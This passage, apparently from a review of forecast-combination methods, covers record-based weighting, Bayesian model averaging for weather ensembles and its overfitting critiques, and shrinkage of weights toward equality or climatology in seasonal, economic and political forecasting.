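In the tests, Su and colleagues used Soule and colleagues' common-correlation weights as the weights $s_i$. They chose $\lambda$ by trying candidate values on past data. For each value, they computed the record-based weights from a window of past periods, combined the forecasts for the next period, scored the result, and moved the window forward. They did this for six versions of the method, with different assumptions about the prior and the outcome, and averaged the six forecasts. Their theory shows that as the number of forecasters grows, the method's error shrinks at the same rate as that of the simple average. This doesn't guarantee that the method is more accurate, so the case for using it depends on the tests.

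The first dataset comes from the M5 competition of 2020, in which teams forecast daily sales at Walmart. Su and colleagues took 154 sales series, from company totals down to product departments in single stores, and combined the forecasts of the top 5, 10, 15, 20 or 50 teams. They used the first 21 days of each team's 28-day forecasts as the record and the last seven as the test. The table shows the error of the simple average, scaled so that 1 is roughly the error of a forecast of no change from the day before, and how much each method reduced that error.

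| Teams combined | Error of simple average | Inverse error variance | Common-correlation weights | Record and current forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.348 | 0.17% | −0.83% | 2.26% |
| 10 | 0.353 | 0.38% | 0.11% | 4.74% |
| 15 | 0.351 | 1.02% | 2.27% | 4.53% |
| 20 | 0.354 | 0.98% | 2.56% | 4.24% |
| 50 | 0.368 | 1.74% | 4.18% | 6.22% |

The record alone helped in nine of these ten cases, and adding the current forecasts helped further in all of them. The gain was largest with fifty teams, partly because the simple average was worse with that many, but the method's own error was lowest with fifteen. As the pool grew, the tuning also tended to give the record more influence relative to the current forecasts, which is reasonable if a larger pool contains more weak teams to screen out. However, trusting the record completely, by using only the team with the best recent score for each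 series, gave errors 5% to 13% larger than those of the simple average. Su and colleagues also tried Winkler's weights with every correlation estimated separately, and found them significantly worse than the common-correlation version.

The results are consistent, but the test was narrow. All 154 series cover the same seven days, and many are sums of others, so they provide far fewer than 154 independent trials. The choice of pool also relied on the competition's ranking of teams over the full 28 days, which included the test week. This helps every method in the comparison, including the simple average.

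The second dataset is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly survey of economists' forecasts for the US economy. The test ran from the start of 2000 to mid-2025 and covered forecasts for the current quarter and the next. For each test quarter, Su and colleagues tuned the method on the preceding sixteen quarters and calculated record-based weights from eight-quarter windows. The table gives the reduction in error relative to the simple average, over both lead times. The contribution method keeps only the forecasters whose inclusion improved the average in the past and weights them equally.

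| Quantity | Inverse error variance | Contribution method | Common-correlation weights | Record and current forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth (not adjusted for inflation) | −0.29% | −1.13% | −0.48% | 4.08% |
| Change in unemployment | 4.18% | −48.27% | −0.40% | 5.73% |
| Consumer price inflation | −3.74% | −5.01% | −2.18% | 2.53% |

Methods that used history alone did worse than the simple average in eight of nine cases. The exception was weighting by inverse error variance for unemployment, and there is only weak evidence that the combined method improves on it (p = 0.158). The combined method did better than the simple average for all three quantities, although the difference for GDP growth was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.078). For inflation, nearly all of the gain came from forecasts of the current quarter, where the error fell by 6%, compared with 0.3% one quarter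 ahead.

Su and colleagues suggest that the history-based prior did worse here than at Walmart because participation is voluntary, and economists join, skip quarters and leave. Many have only a few scored forecasts in an eight-quarter window, so their estimated skill is mostly noise, and anyone without a record in the window gets the average precision of the others. At Walmart, the same teams forecast every series on every day. The explanation is plausible, but the two tests differ in other ways too. The survey period includes spring 2020, when US unemployment jumped by about ten percentage points in a month. Squaring the errors gives such quarters a very large influence on the results, and nobody could have learned from the calm years before them who would forecast the jump well.

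## Starting from equal priors and letting recent data set the weights

A forecaster who has little faith in the verification record can give every model the same prior and let recent data set the weights. The forecaster then doesn't have to justify a choice of score, power or discount, and no outcome counts twice, because the prior doesn't use any outcomes. With enough data, the prior hardly matters. For example, if one model's log score is higher than its rival's by 0.1 per outcome, fourteen outcomes are enough to cancel prior odds of 4 to 1 against it.

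That last argument has limits. Steel warns that vague priors on each model's parameters can still move the weights in large samples. Weather forecasters also tend to use only the last few weeks of data, because models and seasons change. Their sample never grows, so the data may never outweigh the prior.

### Fitting the weights to a sliding window

A method of this kind produced the mixture weights for Packwood. Raftery and colleagues first correct each member's bias. They regress the observed temperatures in the training period on member $k$'s forecasts, which gives an intercept $a_k$ and slope $b_k$, and replace the forecast $f_k$ with $a_k+b_kf_k$. At Packwood this raised the NOGAPS forecast from 283.9 K to 285.5 K.

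Next, they centre a normal curve $g_k$ on each corrected forecast, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every member, and add up the weighted curves:

$$p(y\mid f_1,\dots,f_K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,g_k(y)$$

The remaining task is to find the weights and the $\sigma$ that make the observations in the training period most likely. No formula gives them directly, because nobody observes which member was "best" on each occasion. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm gets around this by alternating between two steps. In the expectation step, it uses the current weights and $\sigma$ to divide the credit for the observation at each place $s$ and time $t$ among the members:

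$$z_{kst}=\frac{w_k\,g_k(y_{st})}{\sum_i w_i\,g_i(y_{st})}$$

In the maximization step, each member's new weight is its average credit over all $n$ observations, and the new variance is the average squared error, weighted by credit:

$$w_k=\frac1n\sum_{s,t}z_{kst},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{s,t}\sum_k z_{kst}\,(y_{st}-a_k-b_kf_{kst})^2$$

Suppose two members with equal weights have corrected forecasts of 18 °C and 22 °C, $\sigma$ is 2 °C, and the observed temperature is 21 °C. The warmer forecast gets 0.73 of the credit and the colder one 0.27. Veenhuis's decaying average divides the credit in the same way but uses each observation once, whereas the EM algorithm goes through the whole window repeatedly until the weights stop changing. Raftery and colleagues then fine-tune $\sigma$ to give the best CRPS over the window. The next day they move the window forward and refit everything.

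### The flat prior behind the algorithm

The algorithm contains no explicit prior. If the forecaster added a Dirichlet prior with parameters $\alpha_k$, which sum to $\alpha_0$, and looked for the most probable weights, the maximization step would become

$$w_k=\frac{\sum_{s,t}z_{kst}+\alpha_k-1}{n+\alpha_0-K}$$

When every $\alpha_k$ is 1, the prior is flat, meaning every set of weights is equally likely, and the extra terms cancel to leave the original step. A member's skill then affects its weight only through the training window, so a good record from last year has no influence. To include an older record, the forecaster could raise the parameters as in Bunn's method, where adding 10 to $\alpha_k$ counts as ten wins for member $k$.

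A flat prior does not keep the weights close to equal. If the observation of 21 °C were the only one in the window, and $\sigma$ stayed at 2 °C, the algorithm would eventually give the warmer forecast a weight of 1. The posterior mean of that weight would be only 0.58. Short windows therefore produce extreme weights partly because the algorithm returns the peak of the posterior without accounting for its width. *Improving Bayesian Model Averaging for Ensemble Flood Modeling Using Multiple Markov Chains* notes that hydrologists also usually take fixed weights from the EM algorithm and have paid little attention to the uncertainty in those weights.

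### Results in the Pacific Northwest

Raftery and colleagues tested the method on two-day forecasts for January to June 2000, pooling the stations across the region. They tried windows of 10 to 60 days. Errors fell substantially as the window lengthened to 25 days and changed little beyond that, while longer windows produced wider intervals, so they chose 25 days. They evaluated the method on the same data they had used to choose the window, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

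The calibration was excellent. The 66.7% intervals contained 66.9% of the observed temperatures, and the 90% intervals contained 90.0%. The 90% intervals were 9.6 K wide on average, compared with 28.3 K for intervals based on the spread of all the temperatures in the dataset. The improvement over the raw ensemble comes from the way the forecast variance splits into two parts:

$$\text{variance}=\sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2+\sigma^2$$

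Here $\mu_k$ is the corrected forecast of member $k$ and $\bar\mu$ is the weighted mean. The first term measures the disagreement between members. The second is the error to expect even from the best member, and omitting it understates the ensemble's uncertainty.

The gains in accuracy were smaller. The table gives root-mean-square errors.

| Forecast | Temperature (K) | Sea-level pressure (mb) |
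|---|---|---|
| Best member, uncorrected | 3.15 | 2.90 |
| Average of the five members | 3.18 | 2.73 |
| Best member, corrected | 3.01 | 2.66 |
| BMA mean | 2.94 | 2.59 |

For temperature, BMA's error was 8% lower than the ensemble average's, but only 2% lower than the best corrected member's. Much of the gain probably came from correcting the biases. The comparison did not include an equally weighted average of the corrected forecasts, so we can't tell from it how much the weights contributed.

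### Jewson's objections to the curves

Jewson (2004), in *Probabilistic forecasting of temperature*, criticized an earlier version of the method, from a 2003 technical report, partly because it did not damp the forecasts toward the long-run average. A forecast of unusual warmth is partly signal and partly error, so the best estimate is usually closer to normal. The slopes $b_k$ in the 2005 version damp the forecasts, but fitting each slope separately can damp them too much. Suppose departures from normal have a variance of 1, and two forecasts each add an independent error with a variance of 1. The best slope is 0.5 for either forecast alone but 0.67 for their average, because averaging removes some of the error.

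Jewson also objected that a single number, $\sigma$, sets the average width of the forecast distribution, how much that width varies from day to day, and how smooth the distribution is. If the ensemble's spread is about right on average but its daily changes mean little, the forecaster needs a large $\sigma$ to smooth over those changes and a small one to keep the average width right. A positive $\sigma$ also cannot narrow an ensemble that is too wide. In a simulation by Raftery and colleagues with such an ensemble, the 66.7% intervals contained 72.0% of outcomes and the 90% intervals 91.9%. These errors are small compared with that of the raw ensemble, whose range should have contained 66.7% of outcomes but contained 91.3%.

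Jewson suspected that much simpler methods would do just as well and wanted ordinary regression as a minimum benchmark. A Canadian study soon made a similar comparison.

### The Canadian ensemble

Wilson, Beauregard and colleagues (2007), in *Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System*, applied the method to 16 ensemble members, eight versions each of two weather models. They used a year of forecasts for 21 Canadian stations, from one to ten days ahead. Unlike the earlier study, they fitted the weights separately for each station and lead time, so a 40-day window gave them at most 40 observations to estimate 16 weights.

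Among the windows tested, which ranged from 25 to 80 days, 25 days was clearly too short. The best scores came at about 35 to 50 days, with little difference within that range. With a 40-day window, subtracting each member's average error improved the CRPS by about 0.2 °C, and BMA improved it by another 0.2 °C.

Wilson and colleagues' benchmark was a normal distribution centred on the equally weighted mean of the corrected forecasts, with its width set from past errors. Its CRPS was almost the same as BMA's. BMA's 90% intervals were 20% to 25% narrower, which the team considered the method's real advantage. Narrower intervals are an advantage only if they still contain the outcome 90% of the time, and the team's own checks showed that the BMA distributions were still slightly too narrow.

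The weights could change a lot from one day to the next, even though only one of the forty training days had changed. About three-quarters of the roughly 120,000 fitted weights were small, and in about 500 cases one member received nearly all the weight. Yet when Wilson and colleagues averaged the weights over all stations and the full year, the 16 members had about equal weights, which suggests that none was consistently better than the others.

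Weighting was more useful when the members differed. Wilson and colleagues added a run from unperturbed starting conditions and a model with a slightly finer grid. The finer model received the highest average weight for one-day forecasts. Together, the two additions improved the BMA score by up to 0.1 °C at four days but hardly improved the equally weighted benchmark.

### Hamill's objection and the reply

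Hamill (2007), in a published comment on the Canadian study, argued that the erratic weights came from overfitting. To test this, he used more than two decades of forecasts from one unchanged weather model and kept 14 members that differed only in small random changes to their starting conditions. No member could be better than the others in the long run, so the correct weights were equal and any differences between the estimated weights were noise.

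Hamill fitted the method to four-day forecasts of the temperature about 1.5 km above Montreal, using either the previous 40 days or 22 years of data from the same season. The table gives the CRPS-based skill relative to the long-run average.

| Training data | Weights | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 40 days | Fitted separately | 0.35 |
| 40 days | Equal | 0.38 |
| 22 years | Fitted separately or equal | 0.41 |

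With 40 days of data, running the EM algorithm for longer improved the fit to the training period but worsened it on new days, the usual sign of overfitting. Equal weights closed only half the gap between 0.35 and 0.41, though. The other half presumably arose because 40 days are also too few to estimate the bias and spread well. Hamill suggested using Bates and Granger's inverse squared errors instead, which would have kept the weights closer to equal.

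Wilson and colleagues replied that a forecaster who knows the members are interchangeable should force their weights to be equal from the start. The Canadian members were different models, so their weights could reasonably differ. They also argued that temperatures aloft change more slowly than those at ground stations, so Hamill's 40 days contained less information than theirs.

They tried three variants on their own data, with 18 members and a 40-day window. Equal weights gave worse scores than the original method for the first four days, while stopping the EM algorithm early gave slightly better scores. The best variant gave one shared weight to the eight versions of each model and separate weights to the two extra runs, which left four weights to estimate. It improved the CRPS by 2% to 4% at every lead time, although the original method still had the narrowest intervals.

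Wilson and colleagues conceded a small degree of overfitting but maintained that the forecasts were good. Their results support this, since no variant changed the CRPS by more than 5%. The results also support a milder form of Hamill's diagnosis, because the variant with far fewer weights did better everywhere and stopping the algorithm early also brought an improvement. If the algorithm starts from equal weights, as Hamill's did, stopping it early leaves them closer to equal, much as a prior that favours even weights would.

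### Why near-identical members get very different weights

If two members always make the same forecast, the likelihood depends only on the sum of their weights, so any division of that sum fits equally well. If their forecasts differ slightly, the data favour a particular division, but so weakly that the result is usually due to chance.

Suppose one member always forecasts 0.2 °C more than another, the truth lies halfway between them on average, and daily errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The ideal weights are then equal, but over 40 days the average error varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.32 °C, more than the difference between the two forecasts. In about three windows out of four, the average outcome falls outside the range between the two average forecasts, and maximum likelihood gives all of the pair's weight to the closer member, which may be a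 different one a few days later.

This does little harm while the two forecasts stay 0.2 °C apart, because moving the weight moves the consensus by at most that much. At Packwood, the NGM and ETA forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 over the training period. When Raftery and colleagues removed NGM from the ensemble, the CRPS stayed at 1.62. The University of Washington dropped the NGM run in August 2000. But if two members agree throughout the window and then diverge, the consensus depends heavily on which one happened to get the weight.

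### One weight for interchangeable members

Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting (2010), in *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members*, removed the arbitrary division by giving all interchangeable members the same weight. The expectation step still gives credit to each member separately. In the maximization step, the algorithm averages the credit over the $m_i$ members of group $i$, so that each of them gets

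$$w_i=\frac{1}{n\,m_i}\sum_{s,t}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}z_{ijst}$$

They tested this on one-day temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in 2007, with a 30-day window. The ensemble had eight runs, each with starting conditions from a different global model, and 80 interchangeable runs from a newer system. The table gives the CRPS in °C.

| Ensemble | Before BMA | After BMA |
|---|---|---|
| 8 distinct members | 1.96 | 1.55 |
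| 80 interchangeable members | 2.84 | 1.76 |
| All 88 members | 2.64 | 1.48 |

Before the correction, the 80 weaker runs overwhelmed the eight better ones, and the combined ensemble did worse than the eight alone. After the correction, the combined ensemble did best. When Fraley and colleagues fitted all 88 weights separately, the individual weights became noisy, but the total for the 80 runs hardly changed, and the CRPS was again 1.48. Sharing weights made the computation much faster and the weights easier to interpret, but did not make the forecasts more accurate. It did improve the forecasts in the Canadian data, where each fit relied on 40 observations from one station.

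Grouping also shows that even a flat prior needs to be justified. Before any data arrive, the 80 runs have an expected share of 91% under a flat prior over 88 separate weights, but 11% under a flat prior over the shares of nine groups. Hausfather faced the same choice between runs and models with El Niño. Fraley and colleagues had enough observations that the choice did not matter, but a few dozen might not be enough.

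### Political forecasts

Political scientists adopted the method to forecast conflict and elections. In *Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging*, Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward (2012) used a hold-out sample to set the weights, as Eklund and Karlsson did, and tested the combination on later data. A model that fits the past too closely forecasts the hold-out sample badly and loses weight, so the method needs no separate penalty for complexity.

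In one application, Montgomery and colleagues forecast whether each of 29 countries in Asia, Oceania and the Indian Ocean would have a violent insurgency in a given month. They fitted three statistical models to data from 1999 to 2007, used 2008 and 2009 to set the weights, and tested the forecasts on 2010. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an insurgency and 0 otherwise. A forecast counts as correct if it gave the actual outcome a probability above one half.

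| Forecast | Weight | Brier score, 2010 | Correct, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with effects that vary between groups of observations | 0.85 | 0.08 | 91.1% |
| Model with 27 variables from news reports | 0.14 | 0.06 | 92.0% |
| Deliberately crude model | 0.00 | 0.09 | 89.9% |
| Simple average | – | 0.052 | 92.8% |
| BMA | – | 0.04 | 94.3% |

BMA beat every individual model and the simple average. Its lead over the simple average was about five correct forecasts out of 348. The comparison favoured BMA because the simple average gave a third of the weight to a model that Montgomery and colleagues had deliberately made crude. BMA also rescales each model's probabilities to fit the 2008–09 outcomes, so the weights may not account for all of the gain.

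Rescaling explains why one model received 0.85 of the weight even though it was correct only 87.1% of the time in 2008–09, less often than a forecaster who never predicted an insurgency (91.8%). It ranked the months by risk very well, but its probabilities were too high, and rescaling corrected them. A skill-based prior from the Brier scores of the original forecasts would have slightly favoured the model with 27 variables. A prior for use with this method should therefore be based on the scores of the rescaled forecasts.

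Political records are often much shorter than weather records. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) used a similar combination to forecast coups, revolts and other irregular removals of leaders in up to 168 countries, but its data contained only 45 such events in thirteen years. Presidential elections are rarer still. Montgomery and colleagues combined six models of the US presidential vote. Over the nine elections from 1976 to 2008, the combination had a root-mean-square error of 1.72 percentage points, compared with 2.27 for the best single models.

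But the election weights were unstable. For 2004, Montgomery and colleagues based them on the 13 elections since 1952, and the largest, 0.48, went to a model by the economist Ray Fair, which missed by 4.8 points. For 2008, with one more election in the record, Fair's model had a weight of zero. The largest weight that year, 0.36, went to a model by the political scientist James Campbell, which missed by 6.3 points. The combination missed by only 0.5 points because the other models' errors mostly offset Campbell's. Montgomery and colleagues modified the method in 2015 to pull the weights toward equality, and Andreas Graefe has since reanalysed the method's election forecasts and compared them with simple averages.

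## Pulling the weights toward equality or climatology

When a verification record is short, much of the measured difference in skill between models may be luck. Suppose three models have each forecast ten winters, and one came closest to the outcome six times, another three times and the last once. If the models were equally good, one of them would still come closest in at least six winters about 23% of the time.

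A cautious prior keeps the weights near a safe default until there is enough evidence to move them. Bunn's method adds each model's wins to its Dirichlet parameter, so larger starting parameters make the prior more cautious.

| Wins in ten winters | Weight with parameters of 1 each | Weight with parameters of 10 each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7/13 = 0.54 | 16/40 = 0.40 |
| 3 | 4/13 = 0.31 | 13/40 = 0.325 |
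| 1 | 2/13 = 0.15 | 11/40 = 0.275 |

Setting each parameter to 10 has the same effect as adding thirty earlier winters in which each model won ten times, so the ten real winters make up a quarter of the evidence. The pull toward equality fades as the record grows. After a hundred winters with the same proportions of wins, the cautious prior would give weights of 70/130, 40/130 and 20/130, the same as the weaker prior gave after ten.

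Pulling the weights toward equality adds little error if the models have similar skill. If two models have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a combined error variance of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4% higher. If a lucky streak by the better model leads a forecaster to use weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the variance is 0.825, 38% above the minimum.

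That argument fails if one model is much worse than the others. If every model is poor, equal weights offer no protection, and a safer default is climatology, the long-run frequency of each outcome. If forecasters divide past winters into three equally common categories (dry, normal and wet), climatology gives each a probability of one third.

### Even weights for Australian rainfall

*Merging Seasonal Rainfall Forecasts from Multiple Statistical Models through Bayesian Model Averaging* (Wang, Schepen and Robertson, 2012) combines statistical models that predict Australian seasonal rainfall from climate indices, such as measures of ocean temperature in the Pacific. The method is designed to produce stable weights from records in which luck plays a large part. Unlike the 2005 temperature method, it uses a prior that favours even weights, and it bases the weights on cross-validated performance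 instead of on how well each model fits the past.

A Dirichlet prior pulls the weights toward equality when all its parameters are equal and above 1. In the earlier example, the two forecasts are 18 °C and 22 °C, the standard deviation is 2 °C, and the single observation is 21 °C. Under a flat prior, where both parameters are 1, the EM algorithm eventually gives the warmer forecast all the weight. If both parameters are 2, that forecast's weight converges to 0.60.

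Cross-validation reduces the advantage of models that fit the past by chance. If a forecaster tries twenty useless climate indices, one of them will probably appear related to past rainfall at the usual 5% significance level, and a model built on that index will fit past rainfall better than it predicts new rainfall. In leave-one-year-out cross-validation, the forecaster fits the model without one year at a time and judges it by the density it gives to the omitted year's rainfall. The product of these densities replaces the ordinary likelihood, and the ratio of two models' products is called a pseudo-Bayes factor. Schepen, Wang and Robertson (2012), in *Evidence for using lagged climate indices to forecast Australian seasonal rainfall*, used cross-validated densities to judge the indices themselves over 1950–2009.

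The merged forecasts had positive skill over a larger area because different models were useful in different places. Skill was low in the first half of the year and better in the second, and it held up well when the lead time increased from zero to one month. The merged forecasts also beat a model with two predictors fixed in advance and choosing the model with the best predictive record. Both alternatives rely on a single model, so these comparisons support averaging but don't show how much the even-weight prior contributed.

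Later work extended the approach to forecasts from physical climate models. Strazzo, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Application of a Hybrid Statistical–Dynamical System to Seasonal Prediction*, statistically corrected the forecasts of seven North American models. The correction returns a forecast to climatology if the model's past forecasts had no correlation with outcomes. They then used BMA to merge the corrected forecasts with others based on each model's prediction of El Niño. The merged forecasts were more skillful and better calibrated than the raw ones, although the forecasts based on El Niño added no significant skill for rain and snow. Li, Xü and colleagues (2023), in *A statistical–dynamical approach for probabilistic prediction of sub-seasonal precipitation anomalies*, used a similar method for rainfall in 17 regions of China. Their merged forecasts were reliable at longer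 lead times but needed improvement at shorter ones.

When the models disagree, even weights widen the combined forecast and can give it two peaks. If two forecasts are centred on 18 °C and 22 °C, each with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the disagreement adds 1.4 to the variance of the mixture at weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but 4 at equal weights. The evenly weighted mixture has two peaks and a standard deviation of 2.2 °C. In *Model averaging methods to merge statistical and dynamic seasonal streamflow forecasts*, Schepen and Wang (2014) found that BMA forecasts for 12 Australian locations were sometimes unrealistically wide or had two peaks.

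Schepen and Wang's alternative is to average the forecasts' quantiles instead of their densities. Each percentile of the consensus, including the median, is the weighted average of the same percentile in the two forecasts. In the temperature example, this gives a single peak at 20 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The two methods had similar accuracy and reliability in the streamflow test. But averaging quantiles discards the disagreement between the models, so it could make a forecast overconfident when that disagreement reflects real uncertainty.

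### A minimum weight for every model

Political forecasters have even less data. In the 2012 method of Montgomery and colleagues, adding a single election took Ray Fair's model from the largest weight to zero. Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward explain in *Calibrating ensemble forecasting models with sparse data in the social sciences* (2015) that the standard method works well with many past outcomes, few models and few missing forecasts. Social science data usually lack these features, and the method may then give models the wrong weights.

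Their solution is a "wisdom of the crowds" parameter that guarantees every model a minimum weight. With six models and a minimum of 0.05, for example, no model's weight can exceed 0.75. The minimum prevents a single bad forecast from removing a model from the combination, or a lucky run from giving one model all the weight.

Montgomery and colleagues report that the change made their forecasts of the 2012 US presidential election and the US unemployment rate more accurate. The election is only one outcome, so a better forecast of it could easily be luck. Unemployment is a stronger test because a new figure comes out every month.

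Unlike the influence of a Dirichlet prior, a fixed minimum weight doesn't fade as data accumulate. If one of the six models is useless, it keeps its 5% even after a thousand outcomes. This hardly matters for presidential elections, of which there are only 25 in a century, but it could matter for daily forecasts. The share of the total weight fixed in advance also grows with the number of models. With fifty models, a minimum of 0.01 fixes half of the total.

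The team's software, EBMAforecast, offers both kinds of protection. Its manual page, *Calibrate an ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging model*, describes a minimum weight for the EM algorithm and Dirichlet parameters for Gibbs sampling, which draws many sets of weights from the posterior. By default, the minimum is 0, which imposes no limit, and the parameters are 1, which makes the prior flat.

### Climatology as the prior forecast

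Seasonal forecasters often can't assume that any of their models is skillful, and where skill is very low, whether to trust any model matters more than which one to trust. Strazzo and colleagues cite skill scores as high as 0.68 for the North American models' forecasts of sea temperatures in the El Niño region, but no higher than 0.14 for air temperatures in the northern mid-latitudes.

In 2002, Balaji Rajagopalan, Upmanu Lall and Stephen Zebiak proposed starting from climatology and moving away from it only as far as a model's record justifies. Robertson, Lall and colleagues (2004), in *Improved Combination of Multiple Atmospheric GCM Ensembles for Seasonal Prediction*, describe the method and improve on it. For three equally common categories, the forecast probability of category $k$ is

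$$P_k=\frac{n/3+w\,m_k}{n+w\,m}$$

Here $n$ is the number of years in the climatological record, $m$ is the number of runs of the model, $m_k$ is the number of those runs in category $k$, and $w$ is the model's weight. The formula comes from a Dirichlet distribution over the probabilities of the three outcomes, not over the weights of the models.

Suppose the record covers 30 years and seven of a model's ten runs predict a wet season. If the model has a weight of 0, the probability of a wet season is 0.33. It rises to 0.43 with a weight of 1 and 0.56 with a weight of 5, and it approaches the model's 0.70 as the weight grows. The forecaster chooses the weight under which the combined forecast gives the past outcomes the highest likelihood. A model with no skill therefore gets a weight near zero, and the forecast stays close to climatology.

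Rajagopalan and colleagues combined three models by fitting all the weights together, with climatology as an extra model. The method became unreliable with more models. Robertson and colleagues found that the weights at a location were often exactly zero for all but one or two models, and that the favoured model changed from one grid box to the next. Each fit estimated six weights from fewer than fifty years of data.

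Their revised method never fits more than one weight at a time:

1. Combine each model with climatology on its own and find its best weight.
2. Average the six models' forecasts in proportion to those weights.
3. Combine that average with climatology and find a single weight for it.

Robertson and colleagues also pooled data from neighbouring grid boxes. They repeated the whole procedure 43 times, leaving out a different block of six consecutive years each time, and averaged the resulting weights.

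They tested the method on simulations of 1950–97 from six atmospheric models, scoring only years left out of the fit. The ranked probability score used here is the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and the outcome's, summed over the categories, so lower is better. A forecast of 10% dry, 20% normal and 70% wet scores 0.10 if the season is wet but 1.30 if it is dry, while climatology scores 0.56 in both cases. Compared with climatology, a confident mistake therefore worsens the score much more than a confident success improves it. The table shows the July to September results as percentage skill relative to climatology.

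| Quantity and region | Single models | All runs pooled equally | 2002 method | Revised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall, tropics | −23.6 to −3.2 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Rainfall, outside the tropics | −13.8 to −5.9 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −0.6 |
| Temperature, tropics | −19.8 to 2.2 | 11.8 | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| Temperature, outside the tropics | −12.6 to 1.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 8.2 |

The revised method also beat the equal pool for both quantities and both regions in January to March. The comparison slightly favours the two weighted methods, because they used 24 runs of one model and the pool used only ten. When restricted to the same ten runs, the revised method still beat the pool in every case.

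Outside the tropics, the revised method's main benefit for rainfall was to bring large areas of negative skill up to about zero, which it did by giving climatology more than 80% of the weight in many places. Using climatology everywhere outside the tropics would still have scored slightly better. In West Africa and India, the method improved rainfall simulations that were already skillful, so weighting the models must have helped there too. The 2002 method also included climatology but did slightly worse than the equal pool outside the tropics, which suggests that including climatology isn't enough if the forecaster still fits too many weights.

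Two features of the test make its results look better than those of a real forecast. The models ran with observed sea temperatures, which a forecaster would have to predict, and Robertson and colleagues note that skill falls substantially when those temperatures are predicted. The method also sometimes gave the models high weights for rainfall at high latitudes, where the team expected little skill. Maximizing the likelihood can favour the models heavily even if they beat climatology only slightly over the training years.

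### Ridge regression toward either default

Economists have long estimated combination weights by regressing outcomes on forecasts, which produces erratic results when the forecasts are similar. In 1990, Francis Diebold and Peter Pauly showed how a Bayesian prior could shrink regression weights toward equality. In a simple version, if least squares gives model $i$ a weight of $\hat w_i$, the new weight for a combination of $K$ models is

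$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+g}\,\hat w_i+\frac{g}{1+g}\cdot\frac1K$$

where $g$ is the strength of the prior. Least-squares weights of 1.2 and −0.2 become 0.85 and 0.15 when $g$ is 1, and 0.675 and 0.325 when $g$ is 3.

Ridge regression is a related method that climate forecasters use. It adds a penalty for weights that are far from a target $c$, so the forecaster chooses the weights that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(y_t-\sum_i w_i f_{it}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i (w_i-c)^2$$

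Here $y_t$ and $f_{it}$ are the outcome and the forecasts, expressed as departures from normal, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull. This is equivalent to a normal prior on each weight, centred on $c$. Standard ridge regression uses $c = 0$, which pulls the consensus toward climatology because weights of zero give a forecast of no departure from normal. *A Bayesian Framework for Multimodel Regression* (DelSole, 2007) shows how to build other prior beliefs into the weights, including $c = 1/K$, which pulls the consensus toward the simple average.

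In the following example, two forecasts each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Their covariances with the outcome are 0.6 and 0.5.

| Strength of the pull | Weights, target zero | Weights, target one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 and −0.21 | 0.79 and −0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 and 0.15 | 0.42 and 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.05 and 0.04 | 0.47 and 0.46 |

Without a penalty, the regression gives the second forecast a negative weight even though it is nearly as good as the first. A moderate penalty that pulls both weights toward one half reduces the gap between them from 1.00 to 0.17 but changes their sum only from 0.58 to 0.67. As with near-identical ensemble members, the data determine the total weight of the pair better than how that total is split. In ridge regression, the prior therefore mostly affects the split, whereas the Diebold–Pauly formula above moves every weight the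 same fraction of the way to its target.

*Consolidation of Multimodel Forecasts by Ridge Regression* (Peña and van den Dool, 2008) tested both targets on forecasts of tropical Pacific sea temperatures from nine prediction systems, with 21 years of data. Ordinary regression fitted the training years best but did worse than most single models on years left out of the fit. The table shows how often each ridge method beat the simple average, out of 24 combinations of starting month and lead time.

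| Data used to fit the weights | Target zero | Target of equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's average, one grid point | 12 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| All runs, with neighbouring grid points | 20 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| All runs, whole tropical Pacific | 22 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

Adding data helped much more than changing the target. The improvements were consistent but small, and most of them came from the western Pacific, where the models differed in skill. In the central and eastern Pacific, all the models were good and weighting made little difference. The 24 cases share the same years and overlap in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than 24 independent tests.

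Chen and van den Dool (2017), in *Combination of Multimodel Probabilistic Forecasts Using an Optimal Weighting System*, pulled the weights toward equality but removed weak models entirely. They used eight models' forecasts of North American temperature and precipitation for 1982–2010. At each location, they removed any model whose past forecasts had almost no positive relationship with the outcomes. They then fitted ridge weights to the rest, removed any model with a negative weight, and repeated the fit until all the weights were positive. If no model remained, they used equal weights for all eight.

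On average, the correlation between forecast probabilities and outcomes rose by 0.02 to 0.05 for temperature and 0.03 to 0.05 for precipitation. The largest gains came where the system had removed the most models, and Chen and van den Dool conclude that removing models mattered more than weighting the remaining ones differently. This fits the case for a cautious prior, since equal weights are a good default only after the forecaster has excluded models that should get no weight. Most of the weighted maps still looked much like the equally weighted ones, and the correlation with the observed map rose by more than 0.1 for only about one forecast in ten.

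These gains are probably overstated. At each location, Chen and van den Dool compared equal, skill-based and ridge weights on years left out of the fit, kept whichever did best, and reported its score on those same years. The chosen method therefore never scores worse than equal weights, even if its advantage is luck. The improvement was statistically significant over 4% to 26% of the land area for temperature and 6% to 17% for precipitation, depending on the season, lead time and category. Even without the selection, about 5% of the area would show a significant improvement by chance.

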